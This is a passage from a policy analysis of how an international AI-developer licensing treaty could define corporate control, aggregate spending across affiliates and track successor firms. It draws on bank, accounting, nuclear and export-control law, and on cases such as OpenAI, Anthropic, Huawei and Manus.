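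This test makes Borea part of the Aster group, so the regulator would count the full 1.2 billion dollars. Aster Holdings could avoid this by giving up one of its three seats, but it might still control Borea in practice, for example by lending it managers, holding a veto over its budget, or being its only customer.

### Controlling influence in US bank law

American bank law has a wider test, meant to cover investors who try to run a bank without appearing to own it. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company controls a bank if it has 25% or more of any class of voting shares or controls the election of most directors. A company also controls a bank if the Federal Reserve finds, after a hearing, that the company has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies.

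In 2020 the US Federal Reserve published a scale showing when it presumes that an investor controls a bank. It presumes control when an investor has at least 5% of the votes and does business with the bank worth 10% or more of the bank's yearly revenue or expenses. The business threshold falls to 5% for an investor with 10% of the votes, and to 2% for one with 15%. The Fed also presumes control if an investor holds a third of the bank's total equity, whether or not that equity carries votes.

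This approach suits AI because many investors in developers also sell them chips or cloud services. It would also stop Aster Holdings from escaping by giving up a seat on Borea's board, assuming its 45% of the shares carries 45% of the votes. But whether an investor has a "controlling influence" is a matter of judgment. Under a treaty, officials in Canada and Norway could disagree about the same contracts, and the company would not know in advance which of them was right.

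### Consolidated accounts

Accountants face the same question when deciding which companies belong in a group's accounts. Under the international standard, IFRS 10, a company must consolidate another if it has power over the other's main activities, gains or loses from its results, and can use that power to affect those results. The standard sets no minimum share of votes, so an investor with 48% may have control if thousands of small shareholders hold the rest and have never organized.

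American accounting rules define control first by a majority of votes, then add a test for "variable interest entities", companies that someone controls by other means. Rule-makers tightened that test after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in special partnerships. Under the older practice, Enron could leave a partnership out of its accounts if outsiders supplied as little as 3% of the capital.

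A regulator that relied on consolidation could reuse auditors' work, including their treatment of payments within the group, which matter for a spending trigger. Suppose Aster Labs spent 700 million dollars, including 300 million on computing time from Borea, and Borea spent 500 million, including the cost of supplying that time. Adding the two budgets would count some of the same work twice. Consolidation removes the internal payment and leaves 900 million dollars of outside spending, which is below the trigger. Since internal prices cancel out, Aster could not change the total by changing what Borea charges it.

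### The Aster group under a one-billion-dollar trigger

The choice of test decides whether the group needs a licence.

| Test | How much of Borea's spending counts | Group total | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | None | $700 million | No |
| Share of ownership | 45%, or $225 million | $925 million | No |
| Power to appoint most directors | All | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| 25% of votes, as in US bank law | All | $1.2 billion | Yes |
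| Consolidated accounts | All, minus payments inside the group | $1.2 billion, if there are none | Yes, unless the payments reach $200 million |

For a safety rule, the right figure is 1.2 billion dollars, less any internal payments, because Aster Holdings' three directors decide how Borea uses all 500 million dollars. If they committed Borea's chips to a training run designed at Aster Labs, the run would be just as large as if Aster Holdings owned every share of Borea. Counting only 45% of Borea's spending would measure the share Aster Holdings paid for and omit the rest of what it can direct.

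Aster Holdings should probably hold the licence, with Aster Labs and Borea named in it. A licence held by Aster Labs alone would not bind the board that sets the lab's budget. Borea's other shareholders might object that a minority owner had brought their company under a regulator. But they agreed to let that owner appoint most of the directors, and they could bargain to change this.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

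Real developers are harder to classify than the Aster group. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft held about 27% at the time, but its stake fell to 25% by June 2026 and 24% by September, as Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reported. The Japanese investor SoftBank has about 13% after a further payment in October, according to TNOnline's *SoftBank investe mais US$ 10 bilhões na OpenAI*.

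Nobody owns half of OpenAI, so it has no parent under a majority-ownership test. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) explains that the Foundation appoints the board, so the Foundation is the controller under a test based on directors. Under a 25% ownership test, Microsoft would have counted as a controller in October 2025 but not in September 2026. Microsoft still appeared to be involved with OpenAI, however, receiving $10 billion from their agreements between July and September alone.

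Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, is controlled by its seven co-founders if the test is a majority of shareholder votes, and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the test is the power to elect most directors. Anthropic's pre-listing filing, *Form S-1* (2026), describes two special shares that carry no right to profits. A company belonging to the co-founders holds one, which has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds the other, which elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

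Anthropic's founders own much less of the company than they control. Their individual holdings, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 13% of the total. This figure somewhat overstates their ownership because it includes stock options and some shares that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes on behalf of others.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. But the founders could lose control without anyone selling a share. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels their special share without payment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A regulator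 that tracked only share sales would miss this change. A treaty should recognize that a developer can have two controllers and require notice when either loses its power.

Amazon and Google are a harder problem. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives their stakes as 14.6% and 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but their terms bar conversion while it owns more than 12%. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

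Anthropic's commitment to Google averages more than $16 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. This far exceeds the Fed's 10% limit on business ties, but the limit applies only to investors with at least 5% of the votes. Neither company is near a third of the equity either, so the Fed's scale creates no presumption of control. An official could still find a controlling influence after a hearing. One argument against such a finding is that Anthropic buys from both companies and from Microsoft, so no single supplier can easily dictate to it.

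For OpenAI and Anthropic, these tests affect who is responsible for the licence but not whether one is necessary, since each company exceeds any plausible threshold on its own. If a regulator decided that Google controlled Anthropic, it could also demand Google's records and penalize Google for Anthropic's failures.

### Control by contract in China

Many large Chinese internet groups control their main operating companies without owning any shares in them. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet services, so foreign investors buy shares in a company in the Cayman Islands. That company owns a service firm in China, which signs contracts with an operating company that belongs, on paper, to the group's founders or other Chinese citizens. The operating company pays its profits to the service firm as fees. Its shareholders give the service firm their voting rights, pledge their shares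 to it as security, and grant it an option to buy the shares.

The Cayman parent owns no shares in the operating company but fully consolidates it in its accounts under the American rules on variable interest entities. Alibaba and Baidu, which both train large models, use this structure for parts of their business. If a treaty counted only shares, such a group could divide its research between the service firm and the operating company, and the regulator would have to treat them as unrelated companies.

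Contracts that give one company control of another can also end suddenly. Alipay, a payment business, belonged to the Alibaba group until the group's founder, Jack Ma, moved it into a company that he controlled. In early 2011 he ended the contracts that had kept it under Alibaba's control, and Alibaba removed Alipay from its accounts. Yahoo, which owned about 40% of Alibaba, disclosed this to its shareholders that May. Ma argued that Chinese rules on payment licences had left him no choice. A developer could move a laboratory out of its group in the same way, so the treaty should treat control by contract as control and require the group to report any change to the contracts before it takes effect.

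### The bar on foreign control of US reactors

Nuclear law considers control for a different reason, to exclude certain owners. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license a reactor to a company if the NRC has reason to believe that foreigners own, control or dominate it. The law sets no percentage threshold for foreign ownership. The NRC asks whether a foreign interest has the power, even if never used, to decide matters affecting the company's management or operations.

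Two cases from the early 2010s show how much foreign ownership and control the NRC allowed. The French utility EDF became the sole owner of the company that wanted to build a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. An NRC licensing board rejected the application in 2012, and the commission upheld the decision in 2013. In Texas, a Toshiba subsidiary owned only about 10% of the company applying to build two reactors, but it was paying nearly all the project's bills. The NRC's staff concluded that Toshiba dominated the project. A licensing board disagreed in 2014, partly because the applicant had reserved decisions on nuclear safety for American citizens.

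The Texas ruling is relevant to Anthropic's relationship with Amazon and Google. The applicant depended on an investor's money but was not under the investor's control, because it had rules that kept the investor out of safety decisions. An AI regulator could make such rules a condition of the licence when a developer's cloud provider is also a large investor, whatever the investor's nationality.

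Copying the American ban on foreign ownership of nuclear reactors would be a mistake. Britain could not license Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American, and several other laboratories would have trouble wherever their owners were foreign. Congress relaxed the ban in 2024, exempting most owners from India and from countries that then belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A licensing state could instead require a foreign parent to accept inspections and the jurisdiction of the state's courts.

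### The person at the top

All of these tests can stop at a company, but the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, wants governments to identify the people behind it. Its standard defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Under this standard, investigators first look for people with a controlling ownership interest, using a threshold that each country sets at 25% or lower. If they find none, or doubt that these people actually control the company, they look for anyone who exercises control by other means. If they still find no one, they record the company's senior manager.

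Suppose that two founders own 60% and 40% of Aster Holdings. Both are beneficial owners of Aster Labs. For Borea, a country that multiplies shares down the chain would calculate 0.6 × 45% = 27% for one founder and 0.4 × 45% = 18% for the other, and would register only the larger holder. A country that used the directors test would start from Aster Holdings' control of Borea's board and might register both.

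Anthropic has no shareholder close to 25%, and each founder has one vote of seven in their joint company. Unless officials treat the founders or the trustees as a single group, they would record Amodei as senior manager, a role they would already know about. The standard was written to catch money launderers, who usually own the assets they hide. In AI licensing, it is mainly useful for finding two laboratories that have the same owner but no corporate link, since their spending should be counted together.

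### How BCCI escaped supervision

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972 by the Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi, hid its ownership and split its supervision between countries. Managers in London ran it through companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. Luxembourg's supervisors had legal authority over the holding company, but nearly all of the group's business was in other countries. Until 1987, different firms audited BCCI's two main banks. Neither firm could see the whole group, so BCCI could move a bad loan from one set of books to the other.

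American regulators tried to keep BCCI out of their banking system. In 1982 a group of Middle Eastern investors bought a Washington bank holding company, later called First American, after assuring the Federal Reserve that BCCI would have no control over it. BCCI had secretly lent the investors the money and held their shares as security. The Fed's power to find a controlling influence was already broad enough to cover this arrangement, but the Fed did not establish what had happened until about 1990 because the shareholders had lied and the loan records were abroad.

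In 1992, a year after BCCI's closure, the Basel Committee, a forum of bank supervisors from the leading financial centres, published minimum standards for international banks. Under these standards, each bank should have a home supervisor capable of supervising the whole group on a consolidated basis. A bank should get the consent of both its home and its host supervisor before opening in another country, and the home supervisor should have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. If the host supervisor finds that these conditions are not met, it can restrict the bank or refuse it entry.

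This would translate quite well to AI. If Aster Holdings had its seat in Canada and Borea ran its data centres in Norway, Canada would supervise both. Norway would let Borea operate only if it was satisfied with Canada's supervision, and Norwegian law would have to let Canadian inspectors read Borea's records. The host state's power to refuse matters most because it gives a group a reason to choose a home state that others trust.

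The standards depend on the home supervisor's competence as well as its authority. Before 2008, the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collected deposits from hundreds of thousands of British savers through a branch that Iceland was responsible for supervising. When the bank failed, Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not pay the savers, and the British government compensated them instead. A small country with one very large developer might be in a similar position.

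### Whether evasion would be obvious

Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about developers splitting their budgets to stay below the trigger. They point out that courts already have tests they can apply, and that so few companies are near the frontier that an attempt would be particularly obvious.

The examples from American law differ in usefulness. Veil piercing lets a court hold an owner liable for a company's debts when the company is a mere front and treating it as separate would protect a fraud or serious injustice. Courts do this rarely, and usually after the harm has occurred, which is too late to help decide whether to grant a licence to train. Substantive consolidation lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies. In the Owens Corning case of 2005, a federal appeals court limited it to companies that had behaved as one before going bankrupt, or whose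 affairs were too entangled to separate.

Labour law's integrated-enterprise test is a better model for AI. Judges look at whether companies share operations, managers, ownership and control over their employees, and no single factor decides the case. A regulator could check whether Aster Labs and Borea use the same code, whether researchers move between them without changing contracts, and who decides what runs on the chips. These checks would reveal a link even if the shares were in a friend's name. Banking's common-control tests work before any harm occurs, because an investor needs approval to take control of a bank.

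The argument about visibility is strong for the largest developers. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has about $70 billion of purchases and leases falling due within 12 months, nearly all for computing. Splitting that spending among companies with no more than $1 billion each would take about 70 companies. Even if only half of the money went to research, it would take 35, and they would not pass as independent businesses.

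But companies of that size have little to gain from trying, since everyone knows they are at the frontier. The temptation is greatest for a group like Aster, which would need only two companies, or for a private developer like Moonshot, whose accounts outsiders cannot read. The arrangement can also be made in good faith. Aster Holdings and its partners may have set up Borea as an ordinary joint venture years before the treaty existed. A regulator would then find no obvious cheating but would still have to decide whether to count Borea's spending.

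The BCCI case also weakens the argument, because BCCI was a well-known bank and regulators had been suspicious of it since the 1970s. They lacked proof and the authority to obtain it abroad. An AI regulator might likewise be fairly sure that two companies were under common control, but lose in court because it lacked a shareholder agreement to prove it. The treaty could avoid this by reversing the burden of proof. Companies that share staff, code or chips above a stated level would count as one developer unless they proved they were independent.

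### What the regulator must be able to see

To apply any of these tests, a regulator needs a list of shareholders, the votes attached to each class of share, a record of who has the right to appoint directors, and any agreement that lets one person vote another's shares. It also needs the options and notes that could turn into shares, the largest supply and loan contracts, and a chart of every company in the group. All of this can change between annual reports, so developers should have to report changes within days.

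Companies that sell shares to the public already disclose much about who owns and controls them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits in Anthropic's October filing. They include a list of subsidiaries, the agreements setting up the trust and the founders' company, and two documents that permanently give Amodei the votes of two charities' shares. But American rules let a company black out private terms that it considers immaterial. Anthropic withheld, for example, the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding and several prices at which notes convert into shares. A licensing authority would have to see the full text, since such terms show how much pressure an investor can apply.

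Private developers publish far less about their ownership than listed companies, and official registers fill the gap unevenly. Britain has had a public register of people with significant control since 2016. It covers anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes or can appoint most of its board. For years the registrar did not check the entries, and compulsory identity checks began only in November 2025. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to ownership registers for privacy reasons. Authorities kept their access, so the ruling affects regulators less than journalists, who might have passed them tips.

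A 2021 US law required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Delaware, where Anthropic and many other developers are incorporated, does not ask for owners' names when a company is formed. Secret ownership is therefore a problem in the country with the most frontier developers, as well as in small island jurisdictions.

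Ownership is still hard to trace through offshore centres. The Cayman Islands now collect beneficial owners' names and share them with some foreign authorities on request, but a name on the register can be a nominee's. In a discretionary trust, trustees decide who benefits, so there may be no owner to record until they pay someone. If Aster Holdings put its stake in Borea into such a trust, and the trustee informally followed its wishes, every register could be accurate and still show no link between Aster and Borea.

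Hidden ownership is much less of a problem once a developer applies for a licence, because the regulator can copy the rule American bank supervisors have used since BCCI and refuse any applicant whose ownership it cannot trace. Aster Holdings would then have to open the trust's records or go without a licence. A group is harder to catch if it never applies because each of its companies seems to be below the trigger. To find it, the regulator would have to start from the chips, ask Borea's cloud customers and suppliers who signs the orders, and work back to Aster.

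## Following affiliates, renamed firms and successors

After a regulator has identified a covered developer, the developer can still set up a subsidiary, change its name, move abroad, or sell its best model to another firm. American export control officials have long tried to keep up with such changes. Since 1997 the US Commerce Department has kept a public list of foreign organizations it does not trust with American technology, and it has repeatedly had to add their offshoots.

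### How the Entity List works

Suppliers need an export licence to send American goods, software or technology to an organization on the Entity List, often even for items that other foreign buyers can get without one. The supplier applies for this licence, whereas a developer licence would belong to the developer. Officials generally presume they will refuse these applications, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) (2025), the Commerce Department agency that keeps the list.

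A committee from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. It needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organization has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. According to the Federal Register (2025), a majority of the committee can add a name, but only a unanimous vote can remove or change one. A licensing authority that copied this voting rule would be harder to lobby but slow to correct mistakes.

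Each entry gives a country, a name, known aliases, one or more addresses, and the policy for reviewing export applications. The aliases include abbreviations, alternative translations and former names. A company that changes its name is still the same legal person and stays on the list, but an exporter's screening software may miss the new name until BIS adds it. In 2024 BIS began listing some Hong Kong addresses on their own, because agents there register large numbers of shell companies.

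Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches in the same country but not its subsidiaries, because a subsidiary is legally distinct from its parent. To cover a subsidiary, BIS had to list it separately. Even a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia was not covered unless BIS had listed it too or had information that the goods were going to the Chinese parent. The one advantage of this approach was that an exporter could check a customer by looking up a name.

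### Huawei, Inspur and Zhipu

BIS listed the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019 together with 68 of its affiliates. It added 46 more that August and another 38 in August 2020. So 84 of the 152 affiliates, or 55%, were missing from the first listing, and some stayed off the list for 15 months. This probably overstates the delay, because Huawei may have created some of the 84 after May 2019.

The delay was longer for Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. BIS listed the parent company, Inspur Group, in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. One of them was Inspur Electronic Information, which makes the servers. For two years, American firms could sell it any component that other export rules did not restrict. A 50% ownership rule would not have covered this subsidiary either, because Inspur Group owned only about a third of its shares.

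BIS added Zhipu, the Beijing AI developer that makes the GLM models, and several of its subsidiaries to the list in January 2025, saying its research had helped modernize China's military. Later that year Zhipu adopted the name Z.ai for its international business. In January 2026 it was among the first generative AI companies to go public in Hong Kong, and its shares rose 2,000% in less than six months before losing more than 85% of their value, according to The Business Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). The company continued to train models, including GLM 5.3.

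The listing made it harder for Zhipu to buy American technology, but only a state with authority over Zhipu could forbid it to train models. The Entity List is therefore much more useful as evidence about how to track companies than as an example of how to control them.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS dropped the legally distinct standard in its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule automatically extends restrictions on listed organizations to any foreign company in which they own 50% or more, adding up their stakes as the Treasury does. It applies in every foreign country, so it would cover the Malaysian sales office, but it excludes companies in the United States.

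Exporters can no longer rely on a list of names under this rule, because most of the affiliates it covers are not listed. BIS therefore added a warning to its guidance, Red Flag 29, for exporters who know that a listed organization owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much. Before shipping, they must determine the ownership share, obtain an export licence, or find an exception that applies. An exporter that unknowingly supplies a covered affiliate still breaks the law, although BIS considers the lack of knowledge when setting the penalty.

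Under the old standard, a company could only gain by hiding who owned it. Red Flag 29 changes this for a customer with a known listed owner, which now loses the sale if it will not disclose the size of the owner's stake. A customer that hides the listed owner altogether can still get its goods, at least until someone discovers the owner.

The rule is based on ownership, not control. If Aster Holdings were a listed foreign company, the rule would not cover Borea Compute, because Aster owns only 45% of it, even though Aster appoints most of its directors. BIS treats large minority stakes and shared directors as reasons for more checks, and the committee can still list such a company by name. The committee can also exempt a harmless affiliate, and BIS expected affiliates of Entity List companies to request about 30 such exemptions a year.

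### A rule traded for minerals

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. Washington suspended the rule for a year in exchange for a pause in China's new export controls on rare earths, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* recounts. The Federal Register notice suspended every change the rule had made, including Red Flag 29, and set them to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

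In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the truce would last two months longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the rule's suspension to 10 January 2027. The bureau filed the notice on 5 November, five days before the rule was due to return.

As of early December, BIS appears to have taken no further action on the rule. China's pause on its rare-earth controls also runs out on 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). On 24 November Beijing extended a separate pause, on its ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States, until 27 January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that Xi plans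 to meet Trump again in Miami in December, although Washington has since announced a new 20% tariff on China. Another extension is quite possible.

BIS had argued that national security required the rule, and the government then traded it for minerals. The trade may have been a good one, since American industry depends on Chinese rare earths. But affiliates that BIS treated as a risk in October could buy again in November, and their owners have had more than a year to reduce their stakes to 49%. An entity rule is easy to trade because one agency can suspend it with a short notice and the other side benefits at once.

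Under a licensing treaty, two powerful members could make a similar deal not to investigate each other's subsidiaries. Drafters could make this harder by writing the affiliate test into the treaty, making each member answerable to all the others for applying it, and allowing members to suspend it only by vote. A large state could still quietly neglect the rule, but it could not openly exempt another member's firms as part of a deal, and smaller members would have legal grounds to complain.

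### Manus, from China to Singapore and back

Some companies leave the country where regulators know them best. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind the AI agent Manus, began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025, then recast itself as a Singapore company that summer and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). A developer licence would probably not have applied to the company, since Manus is an agent product and not a frontier model, but its history is still a useful test of how much a company achieves by moving to another country.

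Neither Washington nor Beijing gave much weight to the move. An investment in Manus by the American venture capital firm Benchmark prompted a US Treasury inquiry, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it had completed its purchase of Manus for more than two billion dollars. In April 2026 the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. The authorities also stopped the founder, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China.

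Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus took until September. In June Meta cut Manus off from its internal data and told staff to stop using the product, while the founders tried to raise a billion dollars to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August Manus deleted data that some users had generated since the purchase. The founders and investors did buy the company back, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026), which cites AFP. In October Manus's parent company announced more than 500 million dollars in funding from investors including Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

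By early December Manus was operating from Singapore with more than a hundred staff there, and China had lifted the travel restrictions on both founders. Manus is also recruiting in Beijing for a product aimed at the Chinese market, and Xiao has registered a new company in the city with a capital of 1,000 yuan. UDN's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司* (2026) reports that observers see the company as free of the old Beijing firm's complicated history. Xiao personally owns all of it, so a regulator that checked only Butterfly Effect's subsidiaries would not find it.

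Registering in Singapore did not protect Manus, because its founders were within Beijing's reach. A treaty should not rely on governments detaining people, which most licensing states would not do. The order also came too late to return the companies to where they were before the deal. Manus and Meta had been combining their operations for months, and deleting data does not remove what Meta's engineers learned. It would have been much easier for everyone if the deal had needed approval before it closed.

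### Singapore subsidiaries and American models

Large Chinese companies can open a subsidiary in Singapore instead of moving there. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* described a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with suspected ties to the Chinese military, but that list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases. On the Atlantic Council's reading, export law let a Chinese parent access the models through an unrestricted subsidiary.

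The Affiliates Rule would not have changed this, because it does not extend to companies on the Pentagon's list. American developers set their own policies instead. Google said it allows customers in Singapore and Hong Kong if they do not use its models to train rivals. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its terms. In June it suspended users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of copying its models by using them to train rivals. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. These are accusations by competitors, and no court has tested them.

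BIS has since tried a different approach for chips. An export rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers data centres that provide significant computing power to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS does not have to name the subsidiary or its parent in advance. But the rule gives companies a reason to move their headquarters, as Butterfly Effect had already done for its own reasons. China's Commerce Ministry said that the rule broke understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures, so BIS may come under pressure to suspend this rule too.

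The Atlantic Council compares these methods to those of spyware makers. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. When a spyware firm gets into trouble, its founders and staff often reappear at a new one, so the Atlantic Council wants regulators to track key people as well as companies.

### Consent before a reactor licence changes hands

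Under the US Atomic Energy Act, nobody may transfer a reactor licence, directly or by transferring control of the company that holds it, without the prior written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A merger between two parent companies can therefore need the NRC's consent even if the plant's staff and operator stay the same.

The applicants must identify the buyer and its owners, and show that the buyer has the technical skill and money to run the plant and eventually dismantle it. The NRC publishes a notice, and people with a stake in the outcome can ask for a hearing. If the NRC approves the transfer, with or without conditions, the parties may close the deal. A lender can hold a mortgage on a reactor but needs the NRC's approval to take possession of it.

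The Palisades plant in Michigan shows why the purpose of a transfer matters. Entergy shut the reactor down in May 2022 and sold it the next month to Holtec, which had obtained consent in order to dismantle it. When Holtec then decided to restart the plant, it had to return to the NRC, which in 2025 approved a transfer of operating authority to another Holtec company.

A treaty could adopt most of this for developers. If another firm wanted to buy Aster Labs, the licensing state would review the buyer first. If the buyer had its seat in another member state, both regulators would have to agree, and the old licence would remain in force until the new one began.

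But a licence transfer rule works only if the buyer needs the licence. A reactor's buyer cannot lawfully possess or run the plant without one. An AI developer, however, can sell its weights while keeping its licence, its company and a copy of the weights, and the buyer might never apply to any regulator for a licence.

### Aster Labs sells to Cygnet

Suppose Canada has licensed Aster Labs and orders it to let inspectors see every internal model. Two months later, Aster Labs sells the weights of its best model, with the training code, to Cygnet, a Norwegian company. In the same week, 80 of Aster's 200 researchers resign and start work at Cygnet, which has 20 researchers of its own. Cygnet plans to spend 150 million dollars a year. It has no shareholder, director or lender in common with any company in the Aster group, and no continuing contract with Aster Labs.

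None of the ownership tests would link Cygnet to the Aster group. The spending trigger does not cover Cygnet either, at 500 million dollars or a billion, because Cygnet bought the result of research that Aster Labs had already paid for and needs to pay only for the later refinement.

By the end of the month, Cygnet could have the same model and most of the same team without any inspectors, although Canada could still inspect what remained of Aster Labs.

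BIS listed the Chinese supercomputer company Sugon in June 2019. Within months, former Sugon executives founded Nettrix, which soon became a large supplier of AI servers. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, more than five years after its founding.

### A test for successor firms

American courts usually let a company buy another's assets without taking on its debts. They make an exception when the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, but most courts look for common shareholders or directors, so Cygnet would probably avoid liability.

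Labour law gives a better starting point. In Fall River Dyeing, a 1987 US Supreme Court case, a former manager of a failed textile business and one of its customers had set up a new company, which bought the old plant and machinery and hired mostly former employees. The court held that the new company had to bargain with the old workers' union because there was substantial continuity between the two businesses, despite a seven-month gap and different owners. European courts apply a similar test when a business changes hands. They consider its equipment and other assets, how many staff moved, whether the customers are the same, how similar the work is and how long any interruption lasted.

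A successor test for AI developers could examine these elements:

- **Assets.** The regulator would ask whether the new firm obtained unpublished weights, training code, data or chip contracts from a licensed developer. Weights should count even if the buyer has since refined them or used their outputs to train a smaller model.
- **Staff.** It would count the researchers who moved within, say, a year, and give more weight to those who led training runs.
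- **Continuity.** It would check whether the new firm is carrying on the same project, with a similar model or the same customers, and how quickly it resumed the work.

A sale soon after a refusal or a new licence condition is suspicious and can serve as supporting evidence, but regulators should not have to prove that anyone meant to evade the rules, because that would take too long.

No single element should be enough, and the test should always require a transfer of assets, since researchers who leave without taking anything raise a separate question about the freedom to change jobs. A treaty could presume that a firm is a successor if it obtained unpublished weights or training code and also either hired a third of the seller's researchers or filled a third of its own research posts with them. Cygnet passes both staff thresholds, because it hired 40% of Aster's researchers and they fill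 80% of its research posts. Drafters need both thresholds because a company with 5,000 researchers could hire the same 80 people and fill less than 2% of its research posts with them.

The other buyers in the table are invented too.

| Buyer | What it takes from Aster Labs | What it does next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnet | Weights, training code and 80 researchers | Continues training the model | Successor, needs a licence |
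| Hospital software firm | A copy of the weights | Runs the model unchanged | Not a successor, but must protect the weights |
| Cloud company | 5,000 chips and six technicians | Rents the chips to its own customers | Not a successor |
| Licensed rival | Weights and 30 researchers | Adds them to its own projects | Already licensed, must report the purchase |

Regardless of how much it spent, a successor would have to stop training until it had its own licence. In the meantime, the conditions on Aster Labs' licence would apply to Cygnet, and Aster would have to hand over the model's test and incident records. Otherwise, Cygnet could claim not to know about a danger that Aster's staff had already found.

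Regulators should not have to discover the sale themselves. Aster Labs still needs its licence, so the rule is easiest to enforce through the seller. The treaty could forbid licensed developers to transfer unpublished frontier weights without consent, and require the same consent before a lender takes weights pledged as security. This would be weaker against a developer that was about to close and no longer needed its licence. The regulator would then depend on the buyer's state to apply the successor test.

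Firms could split a sale to stay below these thresholds. The 80 researchers leaving Aster could go to Cygnet and three other companies, 20 to each, with only one company buying the weights. Each company would then have hired 10% of Aster's researchers, though they would still fill half of Cygnet's posts. The regulator would need the power to treat a firm below the thresholds as a successor based on other evidence, such as a shared code repository, and to count firms together when they are working on one project.

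### Buyers who did nothing wrong

Huawei's sale of its Honor phone brand in November 2020 is a hard case for any successor test. Huawei could no longer get the chips it needed, so it sold the whole business to a group of dealers and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen, and kept no shares. Honor kept its managers, thousands of staff and its products, and within a year it was selling phones with American chips again. In 2021, Republican members of Congress pressed the Commerce Department to add Honor to the Entity List, without success.

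Under a test based on assets, staff and continuity, Honor would be a successor. But Huawei had really lost the business, which was the purpose of the listing, and the dealers had done nothing wrong by buying it. Export officials had to ask whether Honor would pass technology back to Huawei. An AI regulator would instead have to ask whether the buyer could train a dangerous model, which would not depend much on the buyer's honesty.

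The treaty should therefore separate the duty to hold a licence from the punishment for not having one. An innocent buyer would still have to stop training and apply for a licence, but would not be fined for training it had already done. Since 2002, American environmental law has similarly spared buyers of polluted land from paying for earlier pollution if they made proper inquiries before the purchase and take reasonable care afterwards. Cygnet could protect itself from a fine by asking for Aster's licence conditions and consulting the Norwegian regulator before it bought the weights. If the regulator had full information when it cleared the purchase, it should not be able to reverse its decision without new facts.

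Firms also need a chance to object before officials call them successors. Before BIS extends an order barring someone from exporting so that it also covers people connected with them, it must notify those people and let them respond. This is one reason it left those orders out of the Affiliates Rule. For AI, though, a regulator might need to halt a training run immediately and hear the company's objections within a week or two.

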